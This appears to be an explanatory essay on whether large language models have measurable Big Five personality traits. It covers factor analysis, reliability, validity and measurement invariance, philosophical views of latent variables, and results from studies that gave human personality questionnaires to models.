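# Psychometric structure in language models: latent psychological traits or output statistics

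## The Big Five, factor analysis and how language models take questionnaires

Psychologists measure personality mainly by questionnaire. A person reads short statements, called items, such as "I worry about things", and rates how well each one fits from 1 to 5. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models and analyze the answers with the same statistical methods they use for people. They look for psychometric structure, a pattern in which answers to related items rise and fall together. In people, this pattern usually has five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

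The results for models conflict. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and found tidy, human-like results in the larger ones trained as assistants. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies of personality tests, by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues, in which the dimensions found in the models' answers were arbitrary and did not match the human ones. The results disagree partly because the groups used different statistics and partly because they counted different things as a respondent.

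### Where the Big Five came from

The Big Five grew out of studies of the words people use to describe personality. In 1884 Francis Galton used a dictionary to estimate how many English words describe character. The idea behind this work, known as the lexical hypothesis, is that the differences between people that matter most in daily life become single words in the language. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged dictionary and listed almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell started with 4,500 trait words from that list and reduced them to 35 variables. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) attributes this reduction mainly to the cost of analysing large sets of variables at the time.

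Cattell believed his variables contained a dozen factors, but others who reanalysed them kept finding five. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, analysed data from eight samples and reported five strong, recurring factors "and nothing more of any consequence".

All of this work used Cattell's variables, so the number five might have been an accident of which ones he chose. Lewis Goldberg, who had preferred a three-factor model, tested that possibility. In research published in 1990, he had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and several methods of analysis gave the familiar five as the first five factors. He then grouped 475 common adjectives into 131 sets of near-synonyms and collected self-ratings and peer ratings, which gave almost the same five factors.

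Each factor covers many narrower traits. In Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), extraversion contrasts talkativeness and assertiveness with silence and reserve, and agreeableness contrasts kindness and trust with hostility and selfishness. Conscientiousness contrasts thoroughness with carelessness, neuroticism includes nervousness and moodiness, and openness contrasts imagination and curiosity with shallowness. The factors summarise how people differ at a very general level, and nobody in this tradition thought that people have only five traits. Whether the factors are also causes inside each person is a separate dispute.

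Goldberg wrote that the selection of words affects the position of the factors "enormously", and a larger sample does not correct this. The problem has complicated the history of the fifth factor most. Early researchers named it Culture because Cattell had left most words about intellect out of his variables, and they dropped the name once those words were restored. Dutch researchers excluded words for intellect and talent, and their fifth factor looked more like rebelliousness.

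Goldberg also had people judge how similar trait adjectives are in meaning, without reference to any particular person. He and Dean Peabody compared data of this kind with ratings of actual people and found quite similar structures, with six factors in the judgements about words and five in the ratings of people. Something close to the Big Five is therefore already present in the vocabulary, which matters more when the respondent is a language model trained on text.

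Studies of language models repeatedly use two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short phrases built around typical adjectives. For example, "original" became "Is original, comes up with new ideas". The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each dimension, and is a free counterpart to a commercial inventory by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae. In both, the score for a trait is the average of the answers to its items. Agreement with some items, called reverse-keyed, indicates a low level of the trait, so the scorer flips those answers before averaging, and a 4 out of 5 counts as a 2.

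On a five-point scale where half the items are reverse-scored, a respondent who picks 4 every time scores exactly 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that human averages in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a fixed answering habit can produce an average that looks human. This makes average scores weak evidence of latent traits. Factor analysis instead uses the correlations between items, which carry more information.

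### The common factor model

Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations by positing a few unobserved quantities, or latent variables, behind the answers. With one latent variable the model is

xⱼ = λⱼξ + εⱼ

Here xⱼ is the answer to item j and ξ is the latent variable, say extraversion. The factor loading λⱼ measures how strongly the item is related to the factor, and εⱼ is whatever is specific to that item, including noise. Sühr and colleagues add a constant to this equation for each item, which disappears once the analyst standardises the items (rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1). The latent variable also has a variance of 1, and the ε terms are uncorrelated with it and with each other.

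Suppose "is talkative" has a loading of 0.8 and "is outgoing, sociable" a loading of 0.7. Extraversion then accounts for 0.64 of the variance in the first item and 0.49 of the variance in the second. Their correlation is

corr(x₁, x₂) = λ₁ × λ₂ × Var(ξ) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.56

since every term involving ε drops out. An analyst works in the other direction, starting from the observed correlations and looking for loadings that would reproduce them. A single correlation is no test at all, because any two loadings whose product is 0.56 will fit it.

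Four items are enough to test a one-factor model. If their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the model implies six correlations, each the product of two loadings. These correlations form three pairs that each cover all four items, and multiplying the two correlations in each pair must give the same result. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Data in which these products differ by more than sampling error rule out a single factor with independent errors.

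The arithmetic does not show what ξ is. Any other shared cause with the same loadings would also give a correlation of 0.56 and pass the four-item test. That cause could be a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, or how sociable a character description in the prompt sounds. Causes can also add up. For example, a trait with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 contributes 0.30 to the correlation, and an unrelated second cause with loadings of 0.5 and 0.52 contributes 0.26, which again gives 0.56.

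Human data also show yea-saying, the habit of agreeing regardless of content. John and colleagues found a yea-saying factor in each of three Big Five questionnaires, and people who yea-said on one tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. The effect was small, and allowing for it left the correlations between matching scales almost unchanged. But the participants were Berkeley undergraduates, so a model's answers need a separate check. Reverse-keyed items help, because a trait should make answers to "is talkative" and "is quiet" correlate negatively, while yea-saying pushes the correlation upwards.

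Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst uses the data to find which items group together. For example, the analyst might enter all 44 BFI items and check whether the talkative, outgoing and quiet ones load on one factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies the pattern beforehand, such as extraversion items loading only on extraversion, and measures how much the correlations implied by that pattern differ from the observed ones.

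Serapio-García and colleagues did not base their case on factor analysis, because they judged that their simulated respondents lacked the random individual variation it needs and that correlations between whole scales were enough for their purpose. They did run an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". In GPT-4o and in Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, over 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the factor expected from human data. The figure was below 45% in two smaller models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The best-known result showing a clear Big Five structure is therefore mostly about scales, while the less orderly results are about individual items, and the same set of answers could in principle produce both.

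### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Its most common index is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items on a scale vary together:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/V)

where k is the number of items, S is the sum of their separate variances and V is the variance of the total score. For the two items that correlate at 0.56, S is 2 and V is 3.12, which gives an alpha of 0.72.

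Alpha also rises with the length of the scale. The BFI, with eight to ten items per dimension, has alphas between 0.75 and 0.90 in North American samples. GPT-4o reached 0.95 or more on all five IPIP-NEO scales, but those scales have 60 items each. At that length, an average correlation of only about 0.35 between items gives an alpha of 0.97. Serapio-García and colleagues computed two further indices because of weaknesses like this one, and the indices can disagree widely. On conscientiousness, the base version of PaLM 62B scored close to 1 on an index called omega and −0.55 on alpha.

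A scale can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the attribute it is said to measure, and psychologists gather evidence for it bit by bit.

Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, so BFI extraversion should correlate strongly with IPIP-NEO extraversion. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits agree much less, so BFI extraversion should correlate only weakly with IPIP-NEO agreeableness. When 829 Berkeley students filled in three Big Five questionnaires, John and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between scales for the same trait and 0.19 between scales for different traits. For models, Serapio-García and colleagues required a same-trait correlation of at least 0.60 that exceeded the different-trait correlations by an average of at least 0.40. Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B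 had a same-trait correlation of 0.82, higher than the students', but failed the second requirement because its correlation between different traits was 0.54. This is roughly what one would expect if some general tendency affected all of its answers.

Criterion validity means that test scores correlate with something outside the test in the way theory predicts. Agreeable people are less aggressive, for example, so agreeableness scores should fall as measures of aggression rise.

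Researchers can check people's descriptions of themselves against ratings by others who know them, but studies of models mostly lack such a check. In *Validation of the five-factor model of personality across instruments and observers* (1987), McCrae and Costa compared adults' descriptions of themselves with 738 ratings by their peers and found correlations between 0.25 and 0.62. These are lower than the figures for large models, but they link two separate sources. Serapio-García and colleagues validated each model's scores against the same model's answers to other questionnaires, including the criterion measures, such as the one for aggression. Agreement is easier to get when the same model answers both questionnaires, particularly if they share vocabulary and answer format.

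Comparing a model's score with a person's requires something further. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its latent variable in the same way in two populations. Sühr and colleagues give the formal version, which comes from William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

In words, respondents with the same trait level y have the same distribution F of answers X, whichever group g they belong to. A man and a woman who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to agree strongly that they are talkative. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings across groups. Researchers can test either version by fitting a confirmatory model to both groups and checking whether its parameters differ. If "is talkative" has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.2 in a language model, the item is a much better sign of extraversion in people, and a 4 from each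 does not mean the same thing. Sühr and colleagues conclude that without such a test, nobody can interpret a language model's score as they would a person's. A failed test could mean that the questionnaire is flawed or that personality works differently in language models, if they have one.

### Putting the questions to a model

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have to convert these probabilities into an answer on a five-point scale, and they use more than one method.

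The usual prompt contains an introductory phrase, one item and the answer options. Serapio-García and colleagues and Jung and colleagues put each item in a separate prompt. If the whole questionnaire ran as one conversation, each answer would be part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, and two items could correlate at 0.56 simply because the model matched its second answer to its first.

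Researchers then get the answer in two main ways. Serapio-García and colleagues could see the probabilities in Google's PaLM models, so they ranked the options "1" to "5" as possible continuations and took the most likely. For the other models, they restricted the output to the permitted options, which has much the same effect. Jung and colleagues, whose questionnaires covered sexism, racism and morality, let the models write their answers and then extracted the number, because earlier work on multiple-choice tasks had found written answers more reliable than first-token probabilities. They kept each model's default temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and ran everything five times.

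The way a model's answers are collected can affect the results. *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), reports mismatches between probabilities and forced choices in tests of language processing, and between forced choices and free-form answers in surveys of values and political opinions. Ye, Jin and colleagues also warn that training data may already contain the published items, in which case a model might partly reproduce material it has seen before.

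Whether the model is instruction-tuned matters even more. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it treats a prompt that ends by requesting a rating from 1 to 5 as a document to continue. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The average correlation between matching BFI and IPIP-NEO scales was 0.04 for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B and 0.80 for the instruction-tuned version. These correlations don't show whether the further training gave the model something like traits or only taught it to fill in a form.

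Calculating a correlation requires varied answers from many respondents, but a model that always picks its most likely answer supplies only one row of data. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore simulated many respondents using persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person. They combined 50 short biographies from a dialogue dataset, containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents. With 419 items across all the questionnaires, each model gave 523,750 answers.

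The authors call these biographies generic, and most are about food, pets and jobs, but a few include psychological details. One describes a person with depression and anxiety who rarely goes out, and another a person who is usually very shy and has trouble getting along with family. A model that used such details consistently would give correlated answers to the neuroticism items because the same biography influenced them.

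Jung and colleagues raise the related worry that results could depend on the particular personas, so they treat each of their 17 models as a single individual instead. With this approach, it is unclear how to build a proper sample of respondents from language models, so they leave Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis out of their evaluation.

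## What the question asks: a fact about minds or a fact about data

Whether a language model has personality traits is several questions at once. A researcher who reports "personality" in a model may mean any of four things, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. The model's answers rise and fall together in a Big Five pattern.
2. The model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing text, encode the traits in that pattern.
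3. The model has a stable disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, and this causes both its questionnaire answers and its other behaviour.
4. The model has a personality in the sense that a psychological subject has one. If it scores high on neuroticism, there is someone who worries.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the next. To predict the next word of a novel, a model has to keep track of which characters are shy, so its activations could encode shyness precisely without the model itself behaving shyly. A model could also have a stable disposition that matches none of the Big Five and never shows up in a factor analysis of its answers.

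Experiments could in principle settle the claims about answers, activations and dispositions. The claim about a psychological subject is at least partly metaphysical, because two people could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about that claim. One might think a trait is just a disposition with the right causes and effects, while the other might think only something with experiences can have a personality.

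This division is an analytical convenience, but Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) make a similar one in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* They give their title two readings. They set aside the first, which concerns emotions, self-awareness and consciousness. The second is whether machines show consistent patterns of behaviour that researchers can quantify. They also set aside the mechanisms behind those patterns, so this reading covers less than the claim about a disposition.

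A disposition can come from training data and still be a disposition, just as people's traits come from genes and upbringing. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) instead contrasts the two, suggesting that human-like behaviour in models may merely reflect tendencies in the data and so may not indicate traits equivalent to those of humans. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert and colleagues, 2024) assumes that models acquire traits because their training text contains traces of its authors' personalities. Stronger evidence against a trait would be that a model has learned which questionnaire answers go together, but that those answers are unrelated to anything else it does.

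### What a factor refers to

How much a Big Five factor in a model's answers would prove depends on what, if anything, the latent variable ξ refers to. Psychologists disagree about this even for people.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of psychological constructs in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. It gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of interlocking laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable properties. In their example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks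 disrupt thinking. Scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Much of this network has no counterpart in a language model, which has no palms and, as far as anyone knows, feels no shocks. The remaining links mostly connect one set of verbal answers to another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct's meaning is "disturbingly loose" when many strands of its network are missing. By that standard, the meaning of "anxiety" would be looser for a model than for a person. They also wrote that a psychologist can treat factors as a convenient frame of reference, but that anyone who calls them real dimensions takes on a substantial burden of proof. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice even for tests of people.

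The same account lets researchers extend a construct to new kinds of things. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room quite differently, but they use one term for both because one theory connects both measurements to the same quantity. Neuroticism could likewise apply to models if enough of the same laws held for them. But researchers would first have to agree on which laws matter. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness persuades the first that it does not. Two researchers would disagree about neuroticism in the same way if only one of them counted felt worry as part of it.

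An operationalist avoids all this by holding that the latent variable is nothing beyond the score. A model that scores 4.2 for extraversion then simply has an extraversion of 4.2. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that if the measuring procedure defines the concept, each questionnaire measures something different by definition. The close agreement between GPT-4o's scores on two Big Five questionnaires could then never show that both measured the same traits. Even within a three-item test, the first two items would define one variable and the last two another.

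For a constructivist, the latent variable is a useful fiction, and a factor model has to fit the data but need not be true. This suits a modest reading of the results, in which the Big Five are a convenient summary of how a language model's answers vary. Some personality psychologists seem to view human traits similarly. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains that one of them compared latent variables to the Easter bunny. Borsboom and colleagues object that psychologists do not use their models as if they were fictions. If John scores higher than Jane on extraversion, a psychologist can still ask whether the test ranked them wrongly, which is possible only if they have a true order. Borsboom and colleagues leave open whether a constructivist could make sense of that question in another way.

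Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defend realism, on which the latent variable exists independently of the test and causes the answers. In the common factor model, answers depend on the latent variable, ξ. Psychologists use this model for dominance because they think being dominant leads people to agree with "I would make a good military leader". For socioeconomic status, researchers usually assume the opposite direction. They calculate it from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status, but an increase in status does not cause a pay rise. Such a summary need not exist apart from the variables used to calculate it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) turns realism into a definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

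The factor model assumes realism in this sense, but a good fit does not show that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues cite a case in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for tests. They also note that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as one that sorts people into six types. A clean Big Five solution from a language model could therefore come from six stock characters rather than five continuous traits.

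Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the 2004 definition to language models. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a persistent self and bodily consequences of threat, and nobody has established these in current models. Lin uses "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon. The argument works well for anxiety but is less convincing for conscientiousness, because being organised does not obviously require a body. Lin also proposes "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming the human mechanism. For conscientiousness, the analog might be systematic structure in responses and formatting that stays consistent with a goal. Such an attribute could exist and cause test scores, and so meet the 2004 definition, without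 being human conscientiousness.

### Correlations without a common cause

The network account, which is unrelated to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, has no latent variable. It holds that items correlate because the things they describe affect one another directly. For example, someone who enjoys parties meets more people, becomes more talkative with practice and gets more invitations. "Extraversion" is then a name for this cluster of behaviors and preferences, not an underlying cause of them.

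Direct effects can produce exactly the correlations that a single factor would. Take three standardised items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whose correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The following equations give the same correlations, to two decimal places, with no latent variable:

x₂ = 0.56x₁ + noise

x₃ = 0.36x₁ + 0.22x₂ + noise

The correlation between x₁ and x₃, for example, is 0.36 + 0.22 × 0.56, or about 0.48. Another equation can add a fourth item in the same way, so data that pass the four-item test for a single factor could still come from a network.

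For a language model, researchers can rule out one version of this account by giving each questionnaire item its own prompt. In a single running conversation, earlier answers can affect later ones directly. Lin notes that if a superficial feature of the prompt determined the first answer, the consistency of the rest would be a product of text generation, not evidence of a construct. With separate prompts, one answer cannot affect another, so the correlations must come from something the prompts share, such as a persona description or the model's learned parameters. A network could still have contributed indirectly, because liking parties and being talkative may have reinforced each other in the people whose writing the model learned from.

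### Differences between respondents and causes within one

Even on a realist view, finding a factor does not establish that any particular respondent has a disposition. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual factor model explains why people differ from one another but not what happens inside each of them. Their example is the claim that Einstein scored well on an intelligence test because he was so intelligent. The model treats Einstein's intelligence as a constant, and a constant cannot covary with his answers. Under the model, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" compares Einstein with some less intelligent person.

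In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, some people followed a one-factor model, others a two-factor model, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole population very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. In real data on the Big Five, the way one person varies over time can also differ substantially from the way people differ from each other.

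Weinberger argues that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within a subject, not only at the level of differences between subjects. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) responds to this argument. If Weinberger is right, a realist about personality factors has to find something inside each respondent. A factor analysis across respondents does not find it, whether or not the argument is right. With language models, the respondents are often personas, and a factor across them describes how one model's answers change with the description in the prompt. A good actor with no particular character of their own could produce the same pattern.

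Language models do have one advantage as subjects, since they allow causal tests that are very hard to run on people. Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height. It makes sense to say that Einstein could have reached a higher shelf if he had been taller, because platform shoes would let him reach as high as a taller man. Psychologists have no comparable way to change a person's extraversion. In a language model, however, researchers can change an internal state, hold everything else fixed and repeat the same items and tasks. If one change shifted both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour that the trait should affect, that would be evidence of a cause within the model.

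### From a stable disposition to a personality

Even if such experiments showed that a stable disposition caused both a model's answers and its behaviour, whether the model had a personality would depend on what one thinks a mind is.

A behaviourist would see no further question. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, explicitly take this position and define traits by what a model outputs for given inputs, in contrast to its internal states. Formally, a trait measure is a function m that assigns a score s to a list of contexts c and responses r:

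m(⟨(c₀, r₀), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

A trait score could be the percentage of questions a model answers truthfully. The smaller the mean squared deviation of a model's scores from a given value s, the more consistently it has the trait. In one experiment, Ward and colleagues drew 100 yes-or-no questions designed to detect anti-LGBTQ sentiment, recorded the percentage of hostile answers and repeated the procedure 100 times. GPT-4 gave fewer hostile answers and was more consistent than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

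This definition is precise and avoids speculation about inner life, but the scores always depend on the chosen inputs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers to questions may not generalise to other contexts, so a model's consistency on the 44 BFI items would not show that it is consistent in conversation. Traits defined this way also cannot explain the model's responses, because a pattern in the responses cannot cause them. A behaviourist who says that a model gave a kind answer because it is agreeable has only said that the answer fits the pattern.

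Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, whatever it is made of. They can therefore deny that a lookup table with a suitable reply to every possible prompt has mental states, even if its replies would satisfy a behaviourist. They could also accept that a language model has a personality. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* makes a similar argument, that human personality emerges from mechanisms such as memory consolidation, reinforcement learning and emotional regulation, with no non-computational ingredient. That supports the possibility of machine personality in general. But there are many such mechanisms, and a disposition that connects questionnaire answers with behaviour on a few tasks would do only a small part of what they do in a person. For a functionalist, much of the apparently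 metaphysical question therefore becomes the empirical one of how much of the human causal role the model's disposition fills.

People who think personality requires experience will not infer a trait from behavioural evidence alone. They can cite a common definition of personality in psychology, by Costa and McCrae, which covers characteristic styles of "thought, feeling and behavior". If neuroticism partly consists in feeling anxious, a system that feels nothing cannot be neurotic, however reliably it produces anxious text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested a compromise for belief. As Ward and colleagues describe it, "belief*" refers to the behavioural and cognitive dispositions that go with a belief, without the experiential ones. Researchers could usefully talk about "neuroticism*" in the same way, but that would not settle whether a model can have ordinary neuroticism.

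Researchers who measure personality in models tend to qualify the word. Pellert and colleagues write that models acquire psychological traits "metaphorically speaking" and that they "exhibit (or mimic)" personalities. Serapio-García and colleagues call what they measure "synthetic" personality. But Pellert and colleagues also say that acquired traits can influence what models do in later tasks, which is a literal, falsifiable claim about a disposition.

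In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) say they borrow the word "personality" from psychology to describe personality-like behaviour, because a machine's thinking and feelings are hard to study. They warn readers not to conclude that models are human or conscious. They test whether a model has a personality by checking whether its scores on the items for one trait vary about as little as a typical person's. Across the five traits, the average person's standard deviations run from 0.99 to 1.06. Those of Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-tuned model, are close, running from 0.87 to 1.08. Jiang and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at the human level too, but its standard deviations run from 1.22 to 1.76. By their own test, the case for personality in GPT-3.5 is much weaker than they suggest, whatever one thinks about its mind.

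### Six criteria for personality

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether language models meet six characteristics of traits from personality psychology, and concludes that models fully meet none.

Traits should be internal factors. Zierahn and colleagues found studies in which models answered consistently across questionnaires and others in which the answers varied considerably with the test format. Traits should also be stable over time, but there is little evidence on this. Some repeated tests gave similar scores, while one study found limited stability. There is more evidence against consistency across situations, with many studies reporting that scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned personality or the other party in a conversation.

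Traits should distinguish individuals, but most models have a similar, socially desirable profile, with high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Traits should also influence behaviour. Personalities assigned in a prompt affect models' essays, social media posts and risk-taking, but models' self-reported traits do not consistently predict honesty, social bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Finally, traits should be apt descriptions, and Zierahn and colleagues argue that items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply to a language model.

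The verdict that models fully meet none of the criteria therefore rests partly on negative findings and partly on missing ones. Some of the negative findings also need careful interpretation. When a model's scores change because a prompt assigns it a personality, the model has followed an instruction. People's scores also change when someone tells them to impress an employer. Cronbach and Meehl treated such changes as a limit on what a test can show about typical behaviour, which is a problem for the questionnaire whether or not the respondent has a personality. Score changes caused by trivial differences in wording are harder to explain this way.

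Under the criterion of individual differences, a trait must explain how people differ. A thousand equally agreeable people would all be agreeable in the everyday sense, but their agreeableness would not meet this criterion, and a factor analysis could not find it. Similarly, if most models have the same profile, that is evidence against a useful agreeableness factor across models, but it does not show that any one of them lacks a disposition to be agreeable.

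Almost all of the six criteria can be tested by experiment, so a later model could do better on them. Consciousness is not one of the six, although Zierahn and colleagues describe human traits as grounded in cognitive and affective processes. They also allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own that would meet all six criteria, and suggest that one could be how strictly a model follows instructions. They object to treating scores on human tests as measures of human traits, which still allows for a psychology of models in other terms.

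### Consciousness and moral status

A Big Five pattern in a model's answers would be almost no evidence that the model is conscious. A short program that printed random rows from a file of human questionnaire answers would reproduce the human factor structure, apart from sampling error, and nobody would think the program had feelings. Finding the traits in a model's activations would add little evidence, since a system can represent a character's sadness without being sad. A stable disposition would be stronger evidence, but mainly for someone who already believes that the right functional organisation is enough for experience.

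The absence of a Big Five pattern would also be poor evidence against consciousness. A conscious being could be unable to fill in a personality questionnaire, as infants are, or could have a temperament that varies along different dimensions.

Neuroticism scores are the easiest to misread, because the items describe worry and distress and a high score can look like a report of suffering. Zierahn and colleagues found that models generally score low. If a high score were a sign of distress, these low scores would be a sign of calm, but Lin notes that training on human preferences can push models towards socially desirable answers, and such training could produce a low score whatever was or wasn't going on inside. Lin makes a similar point about a test of emotional awareness on which ChatGPT reached expert level. The result showed that ChatGPT could write appropriately about emotions, not that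 it had the experiences that emotional awareness presupposes.

Lin warns that claims about AI consciousness, rights or moral status may rest on unvalidated interpretations of test scores. The warning applies equally to claims that models lack moral status because they fail personality tests. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, the Big Five are nearly irrelevant. Whether models have stable dispositions matters more if moral status depends on agency, meaning roughly having goals and preferences of one's own. Even then, a personality questionnaire is a poor test, because a high conscientiousness score describes how someone pursues goals, not whether the goals are their own.

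## The view that some models have a measurable synthetic personality

Serapio-García and colleagues make the most thorough case that some language models have a personality worth measuring. Their paper, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 after a 2023 preprint. They claim that personality measurements in the outputs of some models are reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations", and that prompts can shape this personality, which they call synthetic throughout. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García calls whether models have a personality at all "a loaded question".

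*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) cites the work as showing that models "exhibit stable and interpretable personality profiles". "Stable" seems too strong, because a change to the prompt can move these profiles from one end of the scale to the other.

The argument depends on holding models to the same standards as people. Psychologists cannot observe extraversion directly, so they check whether tests of it are reliable and valid. Serapio-García and colleagues run these checks on models and say that a model validly synthesizes a trait only if its answers pass all of them. Anyone who accepts human scores but rejects a passing model's scores needs a further reason, such as a theory of what traits are or a fault in the checks.

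The newest of the 18 models is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the numbers below come from models that several later generations have replaced.

### Linking the tests through shared profiles

The models belong to the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They include six pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version of the same size. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 75 items from 11 further scales. Those scales cover positive and negative emotion, four aspects of aggression, three personal values and two aspects of how creative people think they are. Research on humans links each scale to at least one of the Big Five traits.

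The IPIP-NEO's items, such as "prefer variety to routine", are more concrete than the BFI's adjectives. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore considered the IPIP-NEO the more demanding test for a language model, and made it their main measure.

Every test uses the same 1,250 simulated profiles, each built around one of the 50 short biographies, so scores from different tests can be correlated. For example, one biography describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. A profile containing it receives one extraversion score from the IPIP-NEO and another from the BFI. The correlation across all 1,250 pairs of scores shows whether the two tests rank the profiles similarly.

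The respondents are therefore descriptions given to a single model. When Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) used 244 models as the respondents instead, in *Personality Without Persons?*, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

### Agreement between the two questionnaires

The table gives average correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI for some of the models. The last row repeats the Berkeley students' figures for comparison.

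| Respondent | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Berkeley students | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

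Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o clear both of the team's thresholds, 0.60 for the same-trait correlation and 0.40 for the difference. No base model has a same-trait correlation above 0.05. The instruction-tuned version has a higher correlation than its base version in all 30 comparisons, which cover five traits in six matched pairs of models. The same-trait correlation also rises with size, from 0.69 for Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.87 with 62 billion and 0.90 with 540 billion. Serapio-García and colleagues think the improvement may level off in large models.

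The base models' failure gives the positive view some support. The team gave them the same items in the same prompts and scored them the same way, so the method does not create agreement by itself. Something in the instruction-tuned models must contribute, even if only the ability to read a description and answer questions about it.

An average of 0.90 is also higher than is usual in people, whose scores on two questionnaires for the same trait generally correlate at 0.6 to 0.8, according to Discover's *How your Facebook updates reveal your personality*. People misread items, get bored and change their minds, which lowers the correlation. The team removed most of that noise by taking each model's most likely answer, so the higher average doesn't necessarily make the models better subjects.

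The models do worse at distinguishing between traits. GPT-4o's average correlation between different traits is 0.42, more than twice the students' 0.19. GPT-4o still passes because its same-trait correlation is so high. GPT-3.5 Turbo fails because of this overlap, as Llama 2-Chat 13B did.

### Emotions, aggression, values and creativity

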